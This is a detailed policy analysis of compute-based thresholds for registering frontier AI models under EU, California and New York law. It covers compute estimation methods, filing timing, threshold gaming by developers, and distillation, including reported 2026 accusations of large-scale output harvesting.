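A threshold covers far fewer companies than models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53's duties for large developers apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no existing model meets the 10^26 threshold, although Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 above it. A public register of training runs would prevent that kind of mistake.

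### Raising the threshold, or letting it move

Erben and colleagues advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because of the work each registered model creates for officials. A registry could easily hold 200 entries, but a systemic-risk model in Europe has to undergo evaluations that someone at the regulator must be able to check. The study's projections of the number of models above 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and many would be previous-generation models that probably pose no systemic risk. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that the few qualified staff could examine them properly.

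The advice has quickly become outdated because training compute, by the study's estimate, grows four to five times a year. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 in mid-2025 would need to be close to 10^27 by the end of 2026 to keep its place relative to the frontier. The EU has kept its threshold at 10^25.

The case for 10^26 is much weaker for a registry that requires only a filing. Heim and Koessler's own principle allows a light duty to start at a lower threshold than a heavy one. A government could require a short filing for every run above 10^25 and reserve evaluations for the largest models. The EU act makes this awkward because a single threshold triggers both notification and the other duties.

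Thresholds are easier to change in some places than in others. The European Commission can amend its threshold by a delegated act, which, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), does not need full approval by Parliament. California legislators removed a power for the attorney general to adjust the definitions by regulation, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. The department must favour definitions that a developer can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

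Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to keep a threshold current, and a determined company could game each of them.

A rule covering the 10 to 20 largest models would give evaluators a predictable workload. But officials can rank only the models they know about, so they would still need developers to report models above some lower threshold. A developer could lower its model's rank by understating the compute used to train it. If the model was near the bottom of the list, the developer could also delay its release until rivals' larger models had displaced it.

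If the threshold were always one-tenth of the largest known run, Grok 4 would put it at 5 × 10^25. Leading developers would then have some control over the rule, since a company could announce an enormous run to raise the threshold above its other models, or keep its largest run secret so that smaller rivals stayed covered. Officials could limit this by using verified filings instead of announcements, and by following the trend across several leading models, which the study suggests is more reliable. Developers would still find it hard to plan, because the threshold might change during a run. Hooker's alternative, a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, has a similar weakness, because its level depends on how many small models the sample includes.

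A review every six months gives companies more notice. The study calculates that each review would have to allow for training compute to double before the next one. However, companies would know the dates and could time their projects around them or be selective about what they told the reviewers. Because training takes two to six months, the study proposes that regulators publish the range in which the next threshold is likely to fall. Regulators could also hold each run to the threshold in force when it began.

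The study leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which could react to a breakthrough between reviews. But a company might then time the disclosure of a striking research result to provoke tighter rules for its competitors, without releasing the model. Such a body also needs technical staff, whom New York's office has only begun to hire.

### When the same ability takes less compute

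The arguments so far have been for raising thresholds, but improvements in training methods are a reason to lower them, because they let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute.

Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in January 2027, and the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year. A rival could match it with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP in January 2028 and 1.1 × 10^25 a year later. The requirement would fall below 10^25 FLOP after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1, years, in early February 2029. From then on, the rival would not have to file in Europe either. Its compute would also be cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the price halves every 2.1 years, so a run that cost Larkfield about $100 million would cost the rival about $5 million.

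The result depends heavily on the rate, which nobody knows well. Epoch AI reports estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. At the slow end a tenfold fall takes almost four years, and at the fast end about 17 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year, and at 60 the tenfold fall would take less than seven months.

Lowering the threshold to catch efficient new models would also catch inefficient old ones. GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, would stay on the list long after far better models had been trained with less compute. A lower threshold would also cover start-ups and universities. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort and leave widely available abilities to other rules. Heim and Koessler add that society may learn to cope with a given ability, making the models that have it less of a concern.

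Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the registry is for. If officials want early warning of new abilities, it should rise with the frontier. Larkfield's filing in 2027 would give them about two years to study the model before developers could reproduce it for $5 million, though only months if Barnett's fastest estimate is right. If officials want an inventory of every model with a given dangerous ability, the threshold has to keep falling, which will eventually make the registry unworkable. Early warning is the more realistic aim. California's legislature partly acknowledged this in SB 53, where it found that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

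A measure called effective compute would try to adjust for better methods by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now, because researchers disagree about which performance to measure and companies closely guard the information about their methods that the calculation requires.

### Extra computation at the time of use

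A developer can also use more computation at inference, when the model answers, instead of in training. The model might reason for longer before replying, or produce many answers from which software picks the best. Several copies can also work on the same problem. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses these techniques. The second model would be at a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. The paper also compares the EU act, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

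Heim and Koessler did allow for improvements after pre-training, which they say can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggested that regulators might add a roughly tenfold safety buffer. A hundredfold substitution would far exceed that buffer.

Extra computation at inference can replace training computation only up to a point. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), returns tend to flatten unless researchers work at length to get past each plateau, so somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual computation might waste most of it. The paper also shows a case in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. A company serving millions of customers cannot spend a fortune on each reply, but somebody who needs the answer to one hard question perhaps can.

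Counting inference toward the threshold would not work well, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model, which the developer may not know when it has to file. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping 10^26 for pre-training and adding a smaller threshold beside it. Erben and colleagues would exclude customers' use from the developer's total but count these techniques when they are part of training.

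According to Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and the models that developers can train below the threshold are not dangerous. Efficiency gains threaten both conditions. Training across many small sites could remove the need for large clusters, and using more compute for inference could make small models dangerous. Barnett notes, though, that a dangerous ability requiring a lot of inference may be practical only on large clusters that are already monitored.

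An international agreement to ban training above a set size would fail badly if either condition broke. A registry can survive a partial failure because it would still record the largest runs, but officials should not take a missing entry as a sign that a model is harmless.

### Revenue, designation and tests

Since compute alone misses some models and catches others needlessly, lawmakers and researchers have looked for something to put beside it.

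California and New York use a revenue threshold. The California Assembly's analysis records that legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' objections. Revenue is easy to check because accountants already calculate it, and the threshold exempts companies that could not afford a compliance department from the heavier duties.

The revenue test also misses companies with plenty of investors' money but few customers. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer that has raised $3 billion, had $200 million in revenue last year and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, would escape the duties that California applies only to large developers. It would not have to register in New York at all. The test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, so if Larkfield's revenue passed the threshold in 2027, it would become a large developer only in 2028.

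Ownership can affect whether a company counts as a large developer. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds together the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, meaning anyone who controls it, is under its control or shares a controlling owner with it. If a supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales bought Larkfield, Larkfield would be a large developer the following January, even if it sold nothing itself. If a cloud company with far greater sales held 30% of Larkfield's shares without controlling it, the cloud company's revenue would not count. The statute's definitions do not say what control means, so lawyers could dispute whether a minority investor that also supplies all of Larkfield's chips and sits on its board controls the company.

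A spending test, like the one in the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, could cover a company like Larkfield before its sales grow. Erben and colleagues warn that training costs are hard to define, because it is unclear whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and that the threshold needs regular adjustment as chips get cheaper. These problems matter less when the test uses a company's total spending over several years, because an error of 20% rarely changes whether the company is covered.

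The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its data, its abilities and how many people use it. One marker is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Designation works well for a popular chatbot but less well for a little-known model, because the Commission has to notice a model before it can designate it. Designation will also usually come after release, whereas a compute threshold can apply before training. California's law gives no official a similar power.

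Capability tests measure what governments care about more directly than compute does, and Heim and Koessler would use them after the compute filter to decide which safeguards a model needs. They reject tests as the initial trigger, partly because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Results can also change with small differences in wording, and a model that fails a test may still have the ability. A company that wanted to stay off a list could choose convenient tests or build its model to do badly on them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* objects that tests also miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. Compute does not reveal those dangers either, but officials can at least use it to identify which models to watch.

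The two methods can support each other. Officials could test the largest registered models to learn when a worrying ability first appears, then run the same tests on smaller models already on the market. In the EU, they could designate any smaller model that has the ability. In New York, a small developer with such a model would still have no duty to register.

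## Counting the compute and timing the filing

A developer close to a threshold has to estimate its training compute to know whether to file. Engineers base the estimate either on the chips that did the work or on the size of the model and its training data. The two methods usually give different figures, which hardly matters for a model far above the threshold but can determine whether a developer has to file for a model near it.

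### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds in use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on useful work. Erben and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre gives a usual range of 20% to 60%, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30% to 50% for large runs. Peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. NVIDIA rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers, so a filer who uses the wrong rating gets a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two.

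Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is a good test because the company published most of the inputs. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page with Meta's figures for the whole family of models, lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the largest one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own paper, reports utilisation of 38% to 43%, and 41% for one of the set-ups with 16,384 chips. With that last figure, the calculation is:

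30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second × 0.41 ≈ 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs only two numbers:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The software then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, and the total comes to six. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

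6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the compute figure Meta reports, but the hardware estimate is 19% higher. Part of the gap arises because the short formula leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the same text. Attention takes more work per token as texts get longer, and Meta used very long texts for about 5% of the training. Erben and colleagues' fuller count, which includes attention, came to 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more than the short formula gives.

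The rest of the gap probably comes from the chip-hours. Meta logged 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the 30.84 million hours include lost time, and a tenth of them were lost, the hardware estimate falls to 4.05 × 10^25, almost exactly the fuller count. Meta's figures don't show whether the total includes lost time, so this explanation is unproven.

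The agreement is also weak evidence, because engineers normally calculate utilisation from the model's design. NVIDIA's formula divides the operations that the design requires for each training step by the number the chips could have done during that step at peak speed. Multiplying the result by chips, time and peak speed gives back the original number of operations. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilisation figure comes from another source, or if the chip-hours come from records that the model's engineers didn't compile.

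### Where the inputs go wrong

Both formulas are simple multiplication, so mistakes come from the inputs. An official who read Meta's paper quickly might mistake the 54 days for the length of the run, when it was the period over which Meta counted interruptions. With 16,384 chips at 41% utilization, 54 days gives 3.1 × 10^25 operations, 18% below the parameter estimate. The chip-hours imply a run of about 78 days on that many chips.

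Chip-hours can be just as unreliable. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens at the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Its developers estimate that training took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, again about 7% more than the short formula gives. They estimate that the main run took around 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime, but that a realistic schedule would be 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip-hours. Multiplying the larger figure by the utilisation achieved while training was going well would give about 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU's threshold, when the model is really a third below it.

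The parameter method is easiest to misapply to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* (2026) follows the standard practice of counting only the active ones. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, has such a model with 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active at a time, and trains it on 15 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while counting all of them gives 9 × 10^25. The smaller figure is right, but an official would need to understand how the model works to know that.

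Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators mainly use the hardware method. It is simple, works for any training technique, and doesn't require developers to disclose their designs and the size of their datasets, which they guard more closely than utilisation. But it counts everything the chips did, so if the law excludes some kinds of work, only the parameter method can separate that work from the rest.

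### Which work counts

The EU act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and one of its recitals includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training examples produced by AI) and fine-tuning. But training now involves models that produce examples, grade answers and practise on their own output, and it is not obvious which of these steps train the model and which prepare its materials.

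Erben and colleagues propose counting by default any computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's parameters. In doubtful cases, a developer would count computation that changes those parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Failed experiments and abandoned versions would not count.

The developer would then report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) would be compared with the threshold. The study bases this proposal on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough information to use both methods. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is within about 18% of each.

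Models vary widely around the average. For a model one standard deviation above it, one estimate is about twice the other, and their geometric mean is 44% above the lower estimate and 31% below the higher one. The 23 models also come from developers who publish their details, which the leading companies mostly don't. The study is inconsistent about the formula, because its annex calls for the harmonic mean, which is lower than the geometric mean whenever the estimates differ. If Larkfield's two estimates were 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.02 × 10^25 and Larkfield would have to file in Europe, but the harmonic mean would be 9.6 × 10^24 and it would not have to.

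The study's last rule would let developers skip detailed accounting for parts of the training that together use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for it. The 20% is the 18% rounded up, on the reasoning that measurement error would hide anything smaller.

This is sensible for a model at five times the threshold, but less so for one close to it. Suppose Larkfield tracks 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and certifies that everything else came to less than a fifth of the total. If the rest was 2 × 10^24, the true total is 1.1 × 10^25. Even if the hardware estimate includes all of it, the geometric mean of 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 is 9.95 × 10^24, and Larkfield stays off the list.

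The smaller uses of compute may also be the important ones. The study cites an estimate that DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's compute on post-training, which gave the model its reasoning ability. By contrast, it puts one fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B at about 1% of that model's pre-training compute.

### Two cases where the line is hard to draw

Erben and colleagues test their rules on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, which took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP, some 500 times less, so counting only the parameter updates would miss nearly all of the compute. They would include the search, because the positions came from the program's own play at that moment and would be much less useful for training a different program.

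Their other case is preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people find useful. Their example is Tülu 405B, a version of Llama that the research institute AllenAI trained further. Developers give prompts to several models, including the one being trained, and another model grades the answers. The developers pair good answers with bad ones, and a frozen copy of the model being trained calculates how likely it is to give each. Training then pushes the model towards the better answer in each pair.

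The study would count only the frozen copy's calculations, which are useful only for this model, and the final training. It would leave out the answers and grades because other developers could reuse them. The counted work took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised that model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

The classification made no difference to Tülu because so little compute was involved, but the reasoning is shaky. Some of the excluded answers came from the model in training, as AlphaGo Zero's moves did, yet the study counts the moves. Reinforcement learning, with its huge numbers of attempts, falls between the two. If Larkfield's model learns from each attempt straight away, this looks like self-play and counts. If Larkfield stores the attempts and trains on them a month later, they look like a reusable dataset, although the same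 chips did the same work. A rule that depends on whether somebody else could use the data requires officials to judge a hypothetical, and developers will naturally judge it in their own favour.

### The Commission's version

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* in July 2025, after taking advice from the expert group that produced the study. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They start from a broader principle, that developers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

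| Type of work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Training data generated by AI | Left out if others could reuse it | Counts, including discarded examples, unless the data is public |
| Training a helper model that scores answers | Usually left out | Left out |
| Failed experiments | Left out | Left out |
| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Only the largest model's compute | All the models' compute |
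| Small items | May go untracked if under 20% in total | No such allowance |
| Method | Both estimates, then their geometric mean | Either method, accurate to within 30% |

The difference over synthetic data matters most. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100. Meta trained Llama 3 partly this way. In each of six rounds, it sampled new data, typically generating 10 to 30 answers to each prompt with its latest model and keeping the one a scoring model rated highest. The Commission's rule handles such cases better than the study's because a developer can look up what it ran and whether it published the result.

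The Commission makes an exception for public data because such data may be indistinguishable from anything else on the internet, but that reason doesn't apply to the company that generated it. As written, the exception seems to let a developer leave out the compute it used to generate data by publishing that data, although this would also give the data to its competitors. Limiting the exception to data that somebody else generated would fix this.

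Data bought from another company causes the opposite problem. If Larkfield trains on private examples from a rival's model, it has to count the compute that produced them, but it cannot measure the rival's chip use directly. It has to estimate the figure, and the guidelines require it to explain how.

The largest disagreement is over combined models. If a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count 10^25 FLOP, reasoning that the combination is not ten times as capable, while the Commission would count 10^26. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could let a developer hide compute behind one large model, and say regulators should reconsider the approach if anyone exploits it.

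The 30% margin also means that Larkfield could estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, below the threshold, when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25, above it. A registry could catch such cases by requiring a filing whenever the top of the developer's range passes the threshold, which adds little work if filing is the only duty. The Commission requires the figure to two significant digits, which leaves a few models exactly at the threshold. Inflection-2's developer announced 1.0 × 10^25, according to Epoch AI, and the law applies only above that number.

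Letting developers choose their method matters even more for small models. The guidelines generally treat a model that produces text as general-purpose once its training passes 10^23 FLOP. One of their anonymous examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters, comes to 6.5 × 10^23 by the hardware method, assuming 50% utilisation. The parameter method would give that total only if the developer had trained the model on about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the examples. The description fits Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. If that is the model, *ÜberWeb* gives it only 5.4 × 10^22 by the parameter method, which is a twelfth as much and below the threshold. The chips may have run less efficiently than the Commission assumed, or been used much of the time for something other than the model's own training.

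New York's statute goes into much less detail. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not mention synthetic data, a method or a margin of error, so the state's new AI office, DIGIT, would have to settle these points. Unlike the EU act, it counts integer as well as floating-point operations. Some experimental models replace most of their multiplications with much simpler operations on single bits. For these, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, based on energy savings. That is hard to reconcile with their own advice, and the Commission's, to count every operation equally whatever its precision.

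### When a developer knows

Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission. That period can start when a provider learns that its model will pass the threshold, and Erben and colleagues list six moments in a model's development when the provider might "know" this.

| Moment | Timing | What the regulator gains | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the infrastructure | 3–12 months before training | The longest warning, with the maximum compute available | A firm plan; the estimate is very uncertain |
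| Designing the model | 1–3 months before | A rough model size and amount of data | A reliable estimate |
| Small-scale experiments | 2–6 weeks before | An estimate based on test results | The final method, which may still change |
| Committing the chips | Days to 2 weeks before | A confident estimate before the main spending | Time to prepare |
| Starting the run | Day 0 | Measurements of actual use | Any chance to act before training |
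| Finishing the run | Typically 2–6 months after the start | The exact total | Any early warning |

The uncertainty in the early rows matters mainly for developers near the threshold. Meta's paper shows how much a company can know in advance. Meta fixed its compute budget first, then chose a model to fit. It trained small models with between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated to the full budget, which was almost 4,000 times larger than the biggest of these runs. This pointed to a model with 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built one with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion. Since the budget was nearly four times the EU threshold, later experiments were unlikely to bring the model below it.

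Filing at the planning stage would still fill a registry with runs that never happen and put commercially sensitive plans in government files for up to a year. Erben and colleagues prefer filing when the developer commits chips to the run, because the compute estimate is then reliable and the developer has not yet used most of the compute. They also propose a fuller filing when training ends and another when the model is final.

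They are inconsistent about when that moment comes. In their table, they put it between a few days and two weeks before training. In their summary, they say developers would know one to three weeks before, and in their recommendation they say three to four weeks.

Under a two-week deadline, the notice can arrive before or after training starts, depending on when the provider commits its chips. If Larkfield commits them four weeks before training and uses the full two weeks, the Commission is notified two weeks before the run begins. If Larkfield commits them three days before, the notice can arrive 11 days into the run. To prevent this, the European Commission expects providers to estimate their total compute before the large pre-training run starts. But a provider that makes its estimate on the last day before the run can still notify after training has begun.

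Whether this matters depends on what officials would do with the extra time. They can't test the model yet, and the study accepts that an early notice reveals little about risk. Its example is a regulator that needs four weeks to set up its tests, but a notice on the first day of a three-month run would leave enough time for that. Earlier notice is more useful if officials want to ask how the developer will protect the model from theft, or to confirm that the declared chips are in place. A registry that cannot refuse a run could require the filing on the day training starts and a correction at the end. The start of a run leaves records, whereas the date a company became certain of something is easy to dispute.

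New York comes close to this. Its law counts a training run as soon as it starts if the developer intends to pass 10^26 operations, so a large company training its first such model seems to be covered from the first day of the run, and should already have its disclosure statement on file by then.

An early deadline in Europe also makes the classification harder to contest. A provider can argue in its notice that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, but before training it can offer only forecasts and comparisons with other models. The Commission accepts forecasts of test scores as evidence, but the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

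### Models that never stop training

The six moments assume that a developer plans a run, carries it out and finishes. Many companies now keep updating a model after release, and some may move to continuous training, in which compute accumulates gradually with no clear start or end. The Commission deals with part of the problem by treating everything a provider does to its own model after the large pre-training run as development of the same model. Later updates therefore add to the running total. (Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.)

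Suppose Larkfield pre-trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 7 × 10^23 every month. The total passes the EU threshold in the fifth month. If Larkfield had planned a year of updates before pre-training, it knew then that the model would cross the threshold and should have notified the Commission. If it approves each update separately, it learns this only when it approves the fifth. The model is the same in both cases, but the first notice is due most of a year earlier. A company that prefers to file late therefore has a reason not to make long-term plans, or at least not to write them down.

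Heavy post-training also shortens the timeline. A developer that spends a large amount of compute on an existing model doesn't need to design a new one and may skip the small-scale experiments, so the first four moments in the table can become a single decision made days before the work begins.

For continuous training, Erben and colleagues suggest requiring notice when a provider commits to a programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. They don't specify the period, and a commitment is no easier to prove than knowledge. The Commission requires providers whose estimate is below the threshold to monitor actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. This should catch a gradual crossing, but providers decide how often to check.

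A fixed calendar would be simpler. Every quarter, a developer could add the compute already used on each large model to the compute it expects to use on that model over the next year, and file if the total passes the threshold. Larkfield would then have to file before its first monthly update, unless it expected to stop after four updates. Quarterly filings would also show how much a model's compute grows after it passes the threshold. The EU's duty to notify arises when a model first meets the condition, so a developer could notify the Commission of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 and then triple its compute through later training without triggering that duty again.

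## Models trained or adapted from other models

The counting rules suit a developer that trains its own model from scratch. A developer that instead changes a published model's parameters, or trains a new model on another model's answers, can use too little compute of its own to reach a threshold.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable.

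A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one. For the text "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 7% and everything else almost nothing. In the classic form of distillation, the student calculates its own probabilities for the same text, and the training software adjusts the student's parameters to bring them closer to the teacher's, token by token. Each token teaches the student more than ordinary text would, because ordinary text shows only the word the writer used, while the teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a plausible mistake and "Tuesday" isn't. The developer needs a copy of the teacher or unusually detailed access to it for this.

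Training on saved answers requires much less access to the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, stores the replies, throws out the poor ones and trains the student on the rest as ordinary text, without the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect such answers, and the teacher doesn't have to be running when training starts. A developer can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts and use the scores for reinforcement learning.

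The student needs little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the search. In reinforcement learning, a model may make many failed attempts at a problem before it finds a method that works, whereas a student is trained only on the worked solutions. The student's developer also normally starts from a pre-trained model that has language skills and factual knowledge.

### How much ability carries over

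DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model was open, meaning that Alibaba had published its parameters. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score to 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school students. Training it on R1's saved answers instead raised its score to 73%, close to R1's own 80%. DeepSeek also trained smaller models on the same roughly 800,000 examples.

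| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student from Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student from Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student from Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student in the table has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and scores seven points lower in mathematics. The smallest does badly on both tests, and its science score isn't far above the 25% that random guessing would earn on four-option questions.

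A student model can also learn from very few examples. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or about a four-millionth of California's threshold. The model's AIME score rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also made it reason for longer. But the run started from a model that had already taken far more compute to train. If Alibaba trained that model on the 18 trillion tokens it reports for the largest data set in that family, the parameter method gives about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

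Narrow skills seem to transfer best. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the model's original compute. They add that small models are still less flexible across subjects than larger ones, and that in 2025 research, reasoning improved broadly at around 1.6 billion parameters. High scores can therefore overstate the general ability of a student model whose training examples resembled the test. This gives little reassurance to a regulator worried about one dangerous skill, because a student could come close to its teacher in that skill even if it fell well short in others.

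### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot AI and over 150,000 from DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, and some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

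Anthropic attributed the accounts to the companies through network addresses, payment patterns and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

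None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. The Chinese government responded later, after US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation with commentary, the commerce ministry rejected the charge and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures* reports that the ministry said Washington had shown neither factual nor legal grounds for the sanctions it was threatening. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, China's foreign ministry separately dismissed a joint US intelligence advisory on distillation as unfounded.

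Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on China, so it has an interest in the finding, and outsiders can't check the account records. Its figures also don't show how much the companies' models gained. Still, the volumes are large enough to matter, because DeepSeek made its R1 students with about 800,000 examples and Muennighoff and colleagues used 1,000. Anthropic says distillation is generally legitimate and that leading companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects to the breaking of its terms of service and regional restrictions, and to students that are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. A registry has to deal with the student however its developer obtained the answers.

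### The clause New York dropped

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, from the State Assembly, treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, regardless of cost. The version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a distilled model only if its compute cost more than $5 million. The model it was distilled from had to have used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.

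A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2025) points out that California's law does not explicitly cover distilled models. New York dropped its own distillation clause when it adopted California's definitions in March 2026.

The clause would have applied mainly to big companies' smaller versions of their own models. The act's safety duties fell only on a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company that had made one $6 million student from a rival's model would have had no safety duties, and it would have needed 17 such students to qualify as a large developer. The clause would also not have put any student on a register, because the registration duty was added by the amendments.

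Its definition of distillation was narrow as well. It covered supervised learning in which a larger model, or its output, helps to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded a model as large as its teacher and, arguably, one that learned by reinforcement learning with the teacher as grader. It might also have excluded a model that matched its teacher only at coding. The teacher had to meet the 10^26 threshold through its own training, so a model distilled from a distilled model would not be covered. A company that bought answers from a rival might also be unable to tell whether the rival's model had passed 10^26.

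### Adapting an open model in New York

The current text of the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) says that a model's compute includes the original training run and any later training or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A separate student model trained on a teacher model's answers is a new model with its own training run, so its total excludes the teacher's training compute. The text doesn't mention the compute used to generate those answers.

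The act's wording is unclear about companies that adapt another firm's open model. Suppose a fictional company, Marwick, publishes a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another, Larkfield, fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24. The adapted model seems to be a frontier model, because the original run counts and the clause doesn't specify who must have carried it out. But the act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold, and Larkfield has used a twentieth of that amount. On the natural reading, Larkfield doesn't have to file.

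The opposite reading would make any hobbyist who briefly fine-tuned Marwick's model a frontier developer, which the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted. The revenue test would keep hobbyists off the register, but they would still have to publish transparency reports. DWT treats those who only use others' models as outside the law but does not discuss companies that retrain those models.

Under the natural reading, a frontier model can go unregistered when the original model is slightly smaller. If Marwick's model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and Larkfield added 3 × 10^25, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The adapted model would meet the definition of a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer, so neither would have to register. New York's AI office could address this by regulation, though a company might object that the statute refers to compute the person has used.

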